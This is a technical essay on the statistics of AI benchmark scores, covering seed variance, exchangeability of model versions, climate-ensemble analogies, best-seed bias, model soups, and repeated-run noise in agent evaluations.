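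Random effects work better when the models are not the main interest. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) studied why language models perform worse in some languages than in others, testing seven models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Their simplest analysis treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, a benchmark effect, a language effect, a model effect and noise, with the model effects drawn from a single normal distribution. This accounts for some models being better than others in every language, which is all the researchers need to study differences between languages.

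The study also attributes 66.7% of the variance on tests of language understanding to differences between models. On reasoning tests the largest share, 46.3%, came from the interaction between benchmark and model, which means that a model's advantage depended on the benchmark. These figures describe the seven models tested, but it is hard to say what larger population they could describe. The models range from 3.5 billion to 122 billion weights, and seven models of similar size would probably have differed less. Six of them form three same-family pairs (Qwen, Cohere and Sarvam), yet a single variance treats two Qwen models as no more alike than a Qwen model and a Sarvam model. And because each model is one checkpoint, its effect includes random variation from its training seed.

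Uppadhyay and colleagues treat languages more carefully by accounting for features known in advance, such as script, family and distance from English. Including these features reduces the unexplained variance between languages by 79% on understanding and 92% on reasoning, so two languages with the same features are much closer to exchangeable than two picked from the full list.

An analyst can do the same for versions, using the release date as the feature. Gelman suggests this for ordered levels: remove the trend, then treat what remains as exchangeable. The mean score of version v, released at time t, becomes

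a + b·t + d(v)

where a is the starting level, b the rate of progress and d(v) the deviation from the trend. In the example of monthly releases, every deviation is zero whether the window is one year or two, so the dependence on the window disappears. This is the best version of the case for random effects, and over a short period of steady progress it seems a reasonable working assumption.

Treating deviations from a trend as random draws depends on the trend having the right shape. Suppose five versions score 60, 61, 62, 64 and 66, so progress speeds up from one point a release to two. The best straight line through them leaves deviations of 0.4, −0.1, −0.6, −0.1 and 0.4. These deviations have a variance even though nothing random happened, and their order isn't arbitrary, since they are positive at the ends and negative in the middle. On a benchmark scored in percent, progress will eventually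 slow and bend the trend the other way, because no model can score above 100.

Even after a trend is removed, versions are still related by ancestry. If a developer finds an unusually good source of data for version 4, versions 5 and 6 will probably use it too, and all three will score above the trend line. Time-series models can describe such persistent deviations, but Gelman notes that there is no natural way to split these structures into exchangeable parts. Fitting such a model also takes more data than a few releases provide.

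### Climate ensembles have the same trouble

Climate scientists faced these problems long before AI developers did. *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) describes the sampling in ensembles of opportunity such as CMIP as "neither systematic nor random". A different set of models could give a different answer even with no new knowledge of the climate.

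Modelling centres also build new versions on old ones and change only what seems to need changing. They all adjust their models to match observations, so the models tend to converge, and few scientists look for settings that fit the past equally well but predict a different future. Tebaldi and Knutti therefore think the spread of an ensemble is probably a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. At the time, the main climate models gave about 2.0 to 4.5 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Several other lines of research gave a substantial probability to values above 4.5 °C, perhaps 6 °C or more.

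Some centres submitted two versions of a model, such as the same ocean joined to two different atmospheres. Near-copies like these distort the variance. If three models project 2, 3 and 4 °C, the variance is 0.67. Adding a copy of the middle model reduces it to 0.5, and adding a copy of the warmest raises it to 0.69. Hewitt and colleagues kept only one version of each model for this reason.

Measuring how closely two models are related is harder. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews attempts to do this for climate models. In one, Boé counted the components that models share, such as the ocean or the sea ice, and found that sharing even one made their results measurably more alike. Boé treated components as the same if only the minor part of the version number differed, as with the land models CLM4 and CLM4.5. Abramowitz and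 colleagues object that centres probably do not number their versions consistently, so versions with similar numbers can differ greatly. Inferring the ancestry of AI models from their names would be difficult for the same reason.

Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013), in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, accept that exchangeability is a judgement and build a method around it. Their earlier slides, *A new statistical framework for analysing multi-model ensembles* (2010), give the main steps. Climate scientists first pick a subset of models that they are willing to treat as exchangeable. Each model's output is then a shared part M plus its own residual R, and the actual climate Y is M plus a discrepancy U. For the average X̄ of m models,

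Var(Y − X̄) = Var(U) + Var(R)/m

U is the error that all the models share. If Var(R) is 1 and Var(U) is 0.25, the error variance is 0.45 with five models and 0.30 with twenty, and it stays above 0.25 however many models are added. Estimating the size of U takes some expert judgement, because it can't be inferred from how closely the models agree.

The method also assumes that the real climate has the same covariance with every model, a condition that *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction* (2021) calls coexchangeability. This condition fails if Y is the next AI version and the models are its predecessors, because the next version will probably resemble the latest one much more than the first. U would also have to include whatever the developer is about to change.

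Treating scenarios as random draws is even bolder. Northrop and Chandler proposed a method for this in 2014, and Hewitt and colleagues used it to study how much carbon the land and oceans would absorb in seven climate models under four scenarios. They estimated superpopulation variances because other models and scenarios are possible. Seven models and four scenarios contain little information about these variances, so the estimates depend partly on the prior, the distribution the analyst assumes before seeing the data. One common prior puts so much probability near zero that a small sample may not overcome it. Hewitt and colleagues chose a prior that avoids this problem and set its width to a quarter of the range of the projections. They concede that setting the width this way uses the data twice, but consider it acceptable because the prior only mildly limits the result.

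Their main findings are probably too large to depend on the prior. Scenarios account for about 90% of the variance in ocean uptake by the end of the century, while differences between models are the largest source of variance for land throughout. The 90% partly reflects how far apart the designers placed the scenarios, and no prior can correct for that.

### When seeds are not exchangeable

Runs of one recipe are exchangeable only if the developer treats them all alike. Lehner and colleagues used only 35 of the 40 members of an American ensemble of climate simulations, because an error had made the other five slightly too warm. In the Canadian weather forecast ensemble, odd-numbered and even-numbered members come from different models. *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model* notes this difference and suggests checking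 the members' ranks, since exchangeable members should each take every rank equally often over many forecasts. If the members fail this check, the analyst can split them into groups that are each exchangeable internally. Training runs on two kinds of hardware might need to be grouped in the same way.

Restarting failed runs changes the population that the reported scores describe. Suppose that 80% of a recipe's runs score 70 and the rest go wrong and score 50. Across all runs, the mean is 66 and the seed variance is 64. A developer who discards every failure and tries again will report a mean of 70 and a variance of zero. The surviving runs are exchangeable with each other, since the same rule applied to all of them, but they represent only the recipe's successful runs. The reported figures are right for someone who will also discard failures and train an average of 1.25 times per usable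 model, but wrong for anyone who trains once and keeps the result.

Runs are not exchangeable if a developer releases only the best one, because the score then determines which run is released. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the recipe mean. Best-of-three scores also have 44% less variance than single runs, so a reader who treated them as ordinary runs would overestimate the recipe's mean score and underestimate the seed variance. Exchangeability also fails when a developer trains new runs until one reaches a target score, because the last run is always the highest.

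Even a seed that nobody chose for its score can bias results if it is used to select a recipe. If a developer tries twenty recipes with seed 42 and keeps the one that scores highest, part of that recipe's success is probably luck, and new runs with other seeds will tend to score lower. To estimate the recipe's mean score fairly, the developer should use only the new runs.

Runs can also share some of their randomness. A developer may run the expensive first stage of training once and repeat only the last stage with new seeds. Those runs are exchangeable with each other, but they all share the random effects of that first stage, so the variance among them does not include the variation that repeating it would add. Climate ensembles that start several simulations from each of a few ocean states have a similar structure for the first years.

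*Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) provides a way to measure how much such groupings matter. The study uses 29 checkpoints of a machine-learned weather model and makes 256 forecasts with each, 7,424 in all. It treats the forecasts from one checkpoint as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and the checkpoint means as draws from another with standard deviation σ. The ratio

R = σ/τ

compares the spread between checkpoints with the spread within them. The study takes a value below 1 to imply exchangeability. That is generous, because two forecasts from the same checkpoint have a correlation of σ²/(σ² + τ²), which is 0.5 when R is 1 and still 0.2 when R is 0.5. Forecasts are fully exchangeable across checkpoints only if σ is zero. For benchmark scores, σ would be the standard deviation between seeds and τ the standard deviation between repeated tests of one checkpoint. A ratio well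 above 1 would mean that training the model again changes its score much more than testing it again.

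## What averaging over training runs does to each component

The measured score of one training run is the sum of three parts:

Y = μ + s + e

Here μ is the recipe mean, s is the seed effect (how far the run's true score lies from the recipe mean) and e is evaluation noise. Both s and e are zero on average, with variances σ_s² and σ_e². Averaging over runs shrinks the seed effect but leaves μ unchanged.

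Suppose a developer has three versions with recipe means of 60, 63 and 66. Each recipe's true scores follow a bell curve with a seed standard deviation of 2 points, so the seed variance is 4. For now, there is no evaluation noise.

### The error for each question

The error in a recipe mean estimated from n runs is the average of n seed effects. These effects are independent, so their variances add, and their sum has variance nσ_s². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ_s²/n. In the example, the standard error is 2 points with one run, 1 point with four and half a point with 16.

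A user of a released checkpoint wants to know μ + s, so the only error is evaluation noise. Averaging m tests of the checkpoint, each on fresh questions, reduces the variance of this error to σ_e²/m, but other training runs do not reduce it.

A noisy test is a small exception. Suppose the evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the developer already knows the recipe mean and the seed variance, which is 4. An unusually high score is then probably partly luck, and the best estimate of the model's true score is only 4/(4 + 2.25), or 64%, as far from the recipe mean as the observed score. Using this estimate lowers the standard error from 1.5 to 1.2 points. Averaging in a second test on fresh questions would instead lower it to 1.1, and would cost far less than the training runs needed to learn the recipe mean.

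A company about to train the same recipe again faces a larger error, because the new run will have its own seed effect. If the company predicts the new score from the average of n earlier runs, the variance of the error is

σ_s² + σ_s²/n = σ_s²(1 + 1/n)

Averaging over more runs reduces the uncertainty in the recipe mean but not the variation between individual runs. Even if the mean were known exactly, 5% of new runs in the example would score more than 3.9 points away from it.

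For a future version, the recipe mean changes too. If it changes by Δ, and the developer uses the average of n runs of the latest version to predict one run of the next, the expected squared error is

Δ² + σ_s²(1 + 1/n)

The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in points, with Δ = 3 for the next version.

| Runs averaged | Recipe mean | One more run | One run of the next version |
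|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The developer could instead extend the trend. A least-squares line through the three versions' averages predicts (4Ȳ₃ + Ȳ₂ − 2Ȳ₁)/3 for version 4, which is 69 if the averages are exact. Seed effects give this prediction a variance of 7σ_s²/(3n), so its standard error is 3.1 points with one run per version and 1.5 with four. More runs make the line more precise but can't show whether version 4 will fall on it.

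### Why versions look further apart than they are

Seed effects also push the scores of different versions apart. Let S² be the sample variance of the k version averages, which is the sum of their squared distances from the overall average, divided by k − 1. Let D² be the same quantity for the true recipe means. Each version average is a recipe mean plus an average seed effect of variance σ_s²/n. The cross terms between the two are zero on average, so the expected value of S² is

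E[S²] = D² + σ_s²/n

In the example, the recipe means lie −3, 0 and 3 points from their average, so D² = 18/2 = 9. The expected variance between versions is 13 with one run per version and 10 with four, and it approaches 9 as more runs are added. With one run per version, seeds account for 4 of the 13, or almost a third.

The correction is to subtract the excess:

estimated D² = S² − (estimated σ_s²)/n

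The estimate of σ_s² comes from the spread among runs of the same version. *Memory or a Clock?* uses the same kind of subtraction to separate the effects of seeds, test maps and evaluation noise, and reports any negative difference as zero.

The correction is right on average but can be far off in a particular case. With three versions and one run of each, S² has a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 9.4. Four runs of each reduce the standard deviation to 4.4, which is still almost half the quantity the developer wants to know.

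With one run per version, the developer cannot apply the correction, because no version has a second run to compare with the first. An S² of 13 could equally come from D² = 9 and a seed variance of 4, from three identical recipes and a seed variance of 13, or from D² = 13 and no seed variance. Testing each checkpoint more often doesn't help, since it reveals only the evaluation noise.

An outside assumption can let the developer separate seed variance from real differences between versions. The developer could assume the same seed variance as a similar recipe, or assume that progress is smooth and treat every departure from a fitted curve as chance variation, much as Hawkins and Sutton did with single climate simulations. The curve method would count a real jump in quality as seed variance.

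### How many runs a comparison needs

The difference between two version averages, each over n runs, has variance 2σ_s²/n because the two seed errors are independent. In the example, its standard error is 2.8 points with one run of each version and 1.4 with four. Version 2's recipe mean is 3 points above version 1's, but version 2 has a 14% chance of scoring lower with one run of each and a 2% chance with four.

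Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe retraining an unchanged recipe as the control condition for any such comparison, because it shows how much scores vary when the developer changes nothing. The scores from two runs of one recipe differ by less than 2.77σ_s (1.96 × √2 × σ_s) 95% of the time. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) use this threshold as the smallest difference worth interpreting between two speech recognition models trained once each. In the example, the threshold is 5.5 points, nearly twice the real gap between successive versions.

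To find how many runs would reveal a real gap δ, suppose the developer calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The measured difference varies around δ, and it exceeds the threshold 80% of the time if δ is at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.80 × √(2σ_s²/n) and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × 2σ_s²/δ²

Detecting a gap of 3 points takes 7 runs of each version, and a gap of 1 point takes 63. The formula assumes that the developer already knows σ_s. If the developer has to estimate it from the same runs, detecting the 3-point gap takes 8 or 9 runs of each version.

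Evaluation noise adds to the seed variance, so σ_s² + σ_e² replaces σ_s² in the formula. If each run's test has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting the 3-point gap takes 11 runs of each version instead of 7. Testing every run four times reduces this to 8, and further testing cannot reduce it below 7.

Real experiments show the same limit. *Memory or a Clock?* compares agents with and without a memory, trained to find and pick up a ball in a small grid world. Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points in their success rates would take 3 seeds per kind of agent, a gap of 10 would take 11, and a gap of 5 would take 43. Testing every agent three times instead of once would only reduce the 43 seeds to 36. Repeated testing helps much more with a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent has learned the task, because the verdict mostly reflects evaluation noise. Detecting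 a 10-point difference in the share of agents that pass would take 93 seeds with one test per agent and 46 with three.

Ginjala and colleagues measured how much worse their model transcribes some accents than others by dividing the highest group error rate by the lowest. Enlarging the test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 made the evaluation error bar nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

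Comparing two recipes in pairs that share a seed reduces the number of runs needed only if seeds that raise one recipe's score also tend to raise the other's. If the correlation between paired runs is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ_s²(1 − ρ) instead of 2σ_s². *Memory or a Clock?* pairs its agents this way. The standard deviations across seeds are 8.7 points with memory and 8.2 without, so the difference between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points. The paper's error bar for the average gap implies a standard deviation of about 12 points for the paired differences too, so sharing seeds reduced the variance little or not at all.

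### How well a few runs measure seed variance

All these formulas use σ_s, and an estimate of it from only a few runs is imprecise. If scores are normally distributed, the sample variance times (n − 1)/σ_s² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives the 95% intervals below.

| Runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
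| 6 | 0.62 to 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

This uncertainty also widens the error bar for the mean. With three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors from the mean instead of 1.96. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of language model designs, uses this multiplier for its three seeds per design. If the sample standard deviation is 2 points, the larger multiplier widens the interval for the recipe mean from ±2.3 to ±5.0 points. The interval for the score of one further run is ±9.9 points.

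Required sample sizes depend on the square of σ_s, so they are more uncertain than σ_s itself. Ginjala and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 0.5 in the accent ratio would take 94 seeds per model. They estimated σ_s from only six runs, so the chi-square formula gives a range of about 37 to 560 seeds. They describe their figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude and interpret 94 as more seeds than anyone will train.

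Pooling variance estimates from several recipes avoids the need to train any one recipe many times. Each recipe with n runs contributes n − 1 degrees of freedom, and the pooled variance is the average of the sample variances, weighted by their degrees of freedom. Four runs of each of the three versions give 3 × 3 = 9 degrees of freedom, the same as ten runs of a single version. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) pools its seed estimates over five tokenizers (programs that cut text into the pieces a model reads).

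Pooling works only if the recipes have the same seed variance, and borrowing an estimate from a smaller or cheaper experiment requires the same assumption. For a difference of 0.5 in the same ratio, but between ethnic groups, Ginjala and colleagues needed five seeds with 460 hours of training speech and one seed with 960 hours. They recommend estimating the required number of seeds again for each setting.

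### Repeating only the last stage of training

Language models first learn from a very large amount of text (pretraining) and then learn to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training). Developers who repeat only post-training, which is much cheaper, get runs that all share the random effects of a single pretraining run. Statisticians call this design nested.

If a developer does n_B pretraining runs and gives each one n_P post-training runs, the variance of the overall average is

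σ_B²/n_B + σ_P²/(n_B n_P)

where σ_B² is the variance between pretraining runs and σ_P² is the variance between post-training runs of the same pretrained model. Extra post-training runs reduce only the second term.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) estimated both parts from 150 small language models. The models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining seeds per dataset and two post-training seeds per pretrained model. Each model's score was the percentage of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around safety training) that it did not refuse. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training runs.

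| Pretraining runs | Post-training runs of each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |

Two complete runs give a more precise average than one pretraining run with four post-training runs. The estimates behind these figures are uncertain, but by the formula, two complete runs are more precise whenever σ_B² is more than half of σ_P². With a single pretraining run, the standard error cannot fall below 2.7 points, however many times the developer repeats post-training. To reduce the standard error to 1 point, the developer would need 12 pretraining runs with one post-training run each.

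Cost can still justify some repetition of the cheap stage. If a pretraining run costs C_B and a post-training run C_P, the most precise average for a given budget comes from

n_P = √(C_B σ_P²/(C_P σ_B²))

If pretraining cost 100 times as much as post-training, the best choice under Chang and colleagues' estimates would be about eight post-training runs per pretrained model.

### Runs crossed with test questions

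Every training run answers the same test questions, so questions are crossed with runs, and averaging over runs cannot remove the error that comes from a benchmark happening to contain easy questions. Generalizability theory, developed for test scores and human ratings, deals with such designs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to ratings by language models, divides the work into two steps. A G-study estimates how much variance each source contributes, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict the error of a planned experiment.

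*Memory or a Clock?* applies the theory to training seeds and test maps. With questions in place of maps, the variance of an average over n runs, I questions and T trials per question is

σ_s²/n + σ_sq²/(nI) + σ_t²/(nIT) + σ_q²/I

Here σ_q² is the variance in question difficulty shared by all runs, σ_sq² is the variance from some questions being easier for some runs than for others, and σ_t² is the variance from the same weights giving different answers on repeated trials. Only the σ_q² term lacks an n, so averaging over more runs does not reduce it. That term is needed only for claims that extend beyond the benchmark's own questions to similar ones.

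Suppose each answer in the example scores 0 or 100, with σ_q² = 1,200, σ_sq² = 300 and σ_t² = 800. Their sum is roughly the variance of right-or-wrong answers at 63% correct. With one trial per question, the standard errors in points are as follows.

| Runs | Questions | For these questions | For similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
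| 4 | 4,000 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

For claims about similar questions, going from four runs to 100 gains little more than using a benchmark four times as long.

For the grid-world agents without memory, which were tested on 64 maps, this floor would be ±7.4 points on a claim about new maps. It comes from differences in map difficulty alone, so adding seeds could not reduce the error bar to ±5. When two versions answer the same questions, the question term cancels, so comparisons need fewer questions than absolute scores do. However, part of one version's lead may still come from questions that happen to suit it, which adds uncertainty to a claim about new questions.

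An error bar that omits a source of variance becomes less reliable as the benchmark grows. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, demonstrates this for the choice of prompt wording and of the model that grades the answers. Adding items shrinks the usual 95% interval but not the omitted variance, so the interval contains the right value less often. The same happens if someone tests a single training run of version 2 and uses its error bar for the recipe mean. The usual interval would contain that mean 77% of the time with 1,000 questions and only 35% of the time with 10,000.

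A D-study depends on the variance estimates it starts from. In Kishore's simulated data, the estimated variance between three models is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A plan based on so few models, or so few training runs, can only be a rough guide.

### Reporting the best seed

As developers train more runs, the average score gets closer to the recipe mean, but the best score moves further above it. If scores are normally distributed, the best score exceeds the recipe mean by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three runs, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with 100. In the example, the best of ten runs of version 1 would score about 63.1 on average. A developer who compared that score with a single run of version 2 would, on average, show no improvement.

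*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measures how much reporting the best seed instead of the average raises AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For random forests, which combine many randomly built decision trees, the gain across 1,965 datasets was 0.012 with five seeds, 0.016 with ten and 0.026 with 100. For logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed, the gain was zero. In another experiment, the best of ten seeds added 0.059 on samples of 2,000 rows and only 0.005 on samples of 10,000. The larger samples came from fewer datasets, so sample size may not explain the whole drop.

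When the best run is chosen and scored on the same noisy test, part of its gain disappears on retesting. Suppose each run in the example has independent evaluation noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5, and the best of three measures 2.1 points above the recipe mean on average. Of that gain, 4/6.25, or about 1.4 points, reflects a better run, and the remaining 0.8 comes from evaluation noise.

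*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this "winner's curse" for developers who try many prompts and report the best result. It distinguishes the winner's observed score from the average score that the whole process of searching and choosing would achieve on new questions. Its method repeatedly splits the questions, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result. Developers could do the same with seeds. Training with three seeds and keeping the best model is a legitimate procedure with its own expected score, but a fair comparison would allow the competing recipe three runs too.

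### Averaging weights or answers instead of scores

Averaging the scores of several runs describes models that already exist. Developers can also average the models' weights, number by number, which creates a new model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. *Model soups* (2022) helped popularise the technique for fine-tuned models, and developers often call the result a soup. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a uniform soup, which averages all the runs, from a greedy soup, which also selects among them by adding a run only if it improves the score on held-out data.

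A model with a single weight w shows why averaging the weights from several runs can produce a better model than any of the runs did. Let the model's loss, a measure of error, be (w − 5)², and suppose two runs end at w = 4 and w = 7. Their losses are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. The average weight is 5.5, which has a loss of 0.25. The difference between these two losses, 2.25, is the variance of the two weights.

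*Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian et al., 2026) extends this calculation to full-sized models. If all runs end near the same minimum of the loss, the expected excess loss of one run is B + V, where B comes from an error common to the runs and V from their scatter. Averaging the weights of N independent runs reduces the expected excess loss to B + V/N. Averaging their losses instead gives a more precise estimate of B + V.

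The result depends on the runs ending in the same low region of the loss. If the loss had separate low points at weights of 4 and 7, the average weight of 5.5 could have a higher loss than either. Developers therefore usually average runs that branched from a shared checkpoint. Huang and colleagues also discard any branch whose training loss differs by more than 1% from that of the original run.

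Olmo 3 is a family of open language models. Its developers ran midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, twice for the model with 32 billion weights, changing only the seed. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), averaging the two sets of weights gave a model that scored 2.9 points above the first run and 1.6 above the second on a group of mathematics tests. The averaged model also gained about 1 point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the developers used it for the next stage. Early trials with the 7-billion-weight model showed no similar gain, so that model comes from a single run.

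A newer case shows that averaging models' weights can give a different result from averaging their scores. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained three branches of a small mathematics model, changing the data order and the learning rate. The branches scored 67.4, 66.2 and 64.0 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Those scores average 65.9, but the model with averaged weights scored 68.4. When prompted to reason before answering, it scored 80.2, against 74.6 for the best branch. But on GSM8K, a test of simpler word problems, it scored 17 points below the model the branches started from when neither reasoned first. Prignano and colleagues suspect that the format of the example problems in the prompt caused the drop.

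A soup can also behave differently without scoring better. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tests soups of a model that makes decisions about text. Two runs that differed only in their seed disagreed on 9.5% of decisions. A soup of two runs disagreed with each of them on 5.2%, and its accuracy was not measurably higher.

Developers can instead keep all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote. If three runs each had a 63% chance of answering any question correctly, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 69% of the time. Runs of the same training recipe tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain, and using three models takes three times as much compute as using one.

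Training several runs and combining them, either by averaging their weights (a model soup) or by having them vote on answers, is a new recipe with its own mean score and seed variance. Its score therefore doesn't estimate the mean score of single runs trained with the original recipe. Measuring the new recipe's seed variance would require repeating the whole procedure with different seeds.

Merging can also confound comparisons within a model family. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes averaging several midtraining runs to make the 7- and 13-billion-weight models of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the 1-billion-weight model is instead a single run that the developers chose from several. The score gap between the smallest model and the larger ones therefore includes the effects of both merging and size.

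## Evidence from testing one fixed model many times

Researchers can measure evaluation noise by running a finished model on the same benchmark repeatedly and recording how much its score changes. This takes far less compute than training the model again, so there is much more evidence about evaluation noise than about seed variance.

### Answer noise and question noise

Wang calls the variation from sampling answers "prediction noise" and the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". Plainer names are "answer noise" and "question noise".

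Rerunning a benchmark measures only the answer noise. In one of Wang's examples, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. Every rerun would show the same two-point gap. Across new sets of 100 questions, though, A's score would have a standard deviation of 5 points, so B's lead could easily disappear.

Wang uses a simple statistical model to describe how the two kinds of noise usually compare. For an AI model with average score p, Wang assumes that the chance of success on each question follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most questions near "always right" or "always wrong". This distribution has variance p(1 − p)/2. A single right-or-wrong answer has a total variance of p(1 − p), so half comes from the questions and half from the answers. Real benchmarks depart from an even split, but Wang finds that the distribution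 fits the data well.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their answers is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

If both models tend to miss the same questions, the covariance is positive and the difference between their scores is less noisy. A paired comparison accounts for this, while an unpaired one treats the two scores as independent. Wang works through an example with two models that each score about 50% on HumanEval's 164 questions.

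| Comparison | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Answer noise and question noise each account for half the variance, which explains the middle rows. Averaging removes the answer noise and pairing removes most of the question noise, so either one halves the variance and lowers 11 points to about 8. Doing both would remove all the noise if each question were equally hard for both models. The remaining 1–2 points come from questions that suit one model better than the other.

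Wang applied paired comparisons to more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer noise is usually larger than the question noise that remains after pairing. On MATH-500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half that from answers. For two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it was about a sixth as large. Wang thinks this is because language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so they tend to struggle with the same questions.

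The balance also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. On a test of code reasoning, question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise was larger at 0.8, although total noise stayed about the same.

### More answers or more questions

Averaging more answers helps much less when measuring a single model's score, because the question noise doesn't cancel out as it does when comparing two models. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five attempts per prompt. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five. Even unlimited attempts would narrow the error bar by only 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. The temperature was a low 0.3, so answer noise might matter more at the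 settings many developers use.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) finds a similar split for one model on 87 tasks. The variance between tasks was 0.143 and the variance between attempts at the same task was 0.040, or 22% of the total.

Zhou and colleagues also warn against treating 99 problems with five attempts each as 495 independent results. The error bar would then be about half the correct width for a claim about new problems, and twice the correct width for a claim about these 99.

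The question noise that Wang calls irreducible is fixed for a given benchmark, but a larger benchmark would reduce it. With 656 questions of the same kind instead of HumanEval's 164, every figure in the table would halve, and the smallest gap that is significant with pairing and averaging would be 1–2 points.

New problems cost money to write and check. Zhou and colleagues estimate that repeated attempts become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and that five attempts per problem is best when a problem costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much.

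### Repeated runs of AI agents

An AI agent is a model combined with software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets the model run commands and respond to the results. A small difference early in a run can change everything the agent does afterwards.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gap between agents takes about 9 runs of each, and a one-point gap takes about 36.

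The runs still differed at temperature zero, a setting that should make the model always pick the most likely token (a word or piece of a word). Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Two runs at temperature zero, for example, produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged. One searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

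The 12 standard deviations include only answer noise, but Miller's formula can estimate the question noise they omit. With one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points, so answer noise accounts for about half of the variance. For Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, answer noise accounts for about a quarter.

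Answer noise comes only from tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. The model got full marks on 42 tasks in every run and never got full marks on six others, so its average score barely changed. When *AgentLens* (2026) tested a mid-range model five times, 16 of the 32 test cases had mixed results.

Scores also tend to vary more on tests with fewer questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, gives an average standard deviation of 0.2 points or less on large benchmarks. The most variable tests tended to be small, with 100 or 180 questions.

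*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports one of the larger spreads. Across 23 runs of one agent on 95 tasks, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If results on different tasks were independent, the standard deviation could not exceed 4.7 points at the agent's average score. The excess may be due to chance, or something may have affected many tasks at once in some runs.

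Part of that noise comes from grading, since a second language model judged the results and wrote new criteria each time. Researchers can isolate this part by grading the same answers repeatedly. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), generating new answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as regrading the old ones. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.95 points from grading alone, and 0.70 and 1.21 points from complete reruns. Complete reruns include grading noise, yet 0.70 is lower than both grading-only figures, which suggests that three repetitions are too few to separate grading noise from other variation.

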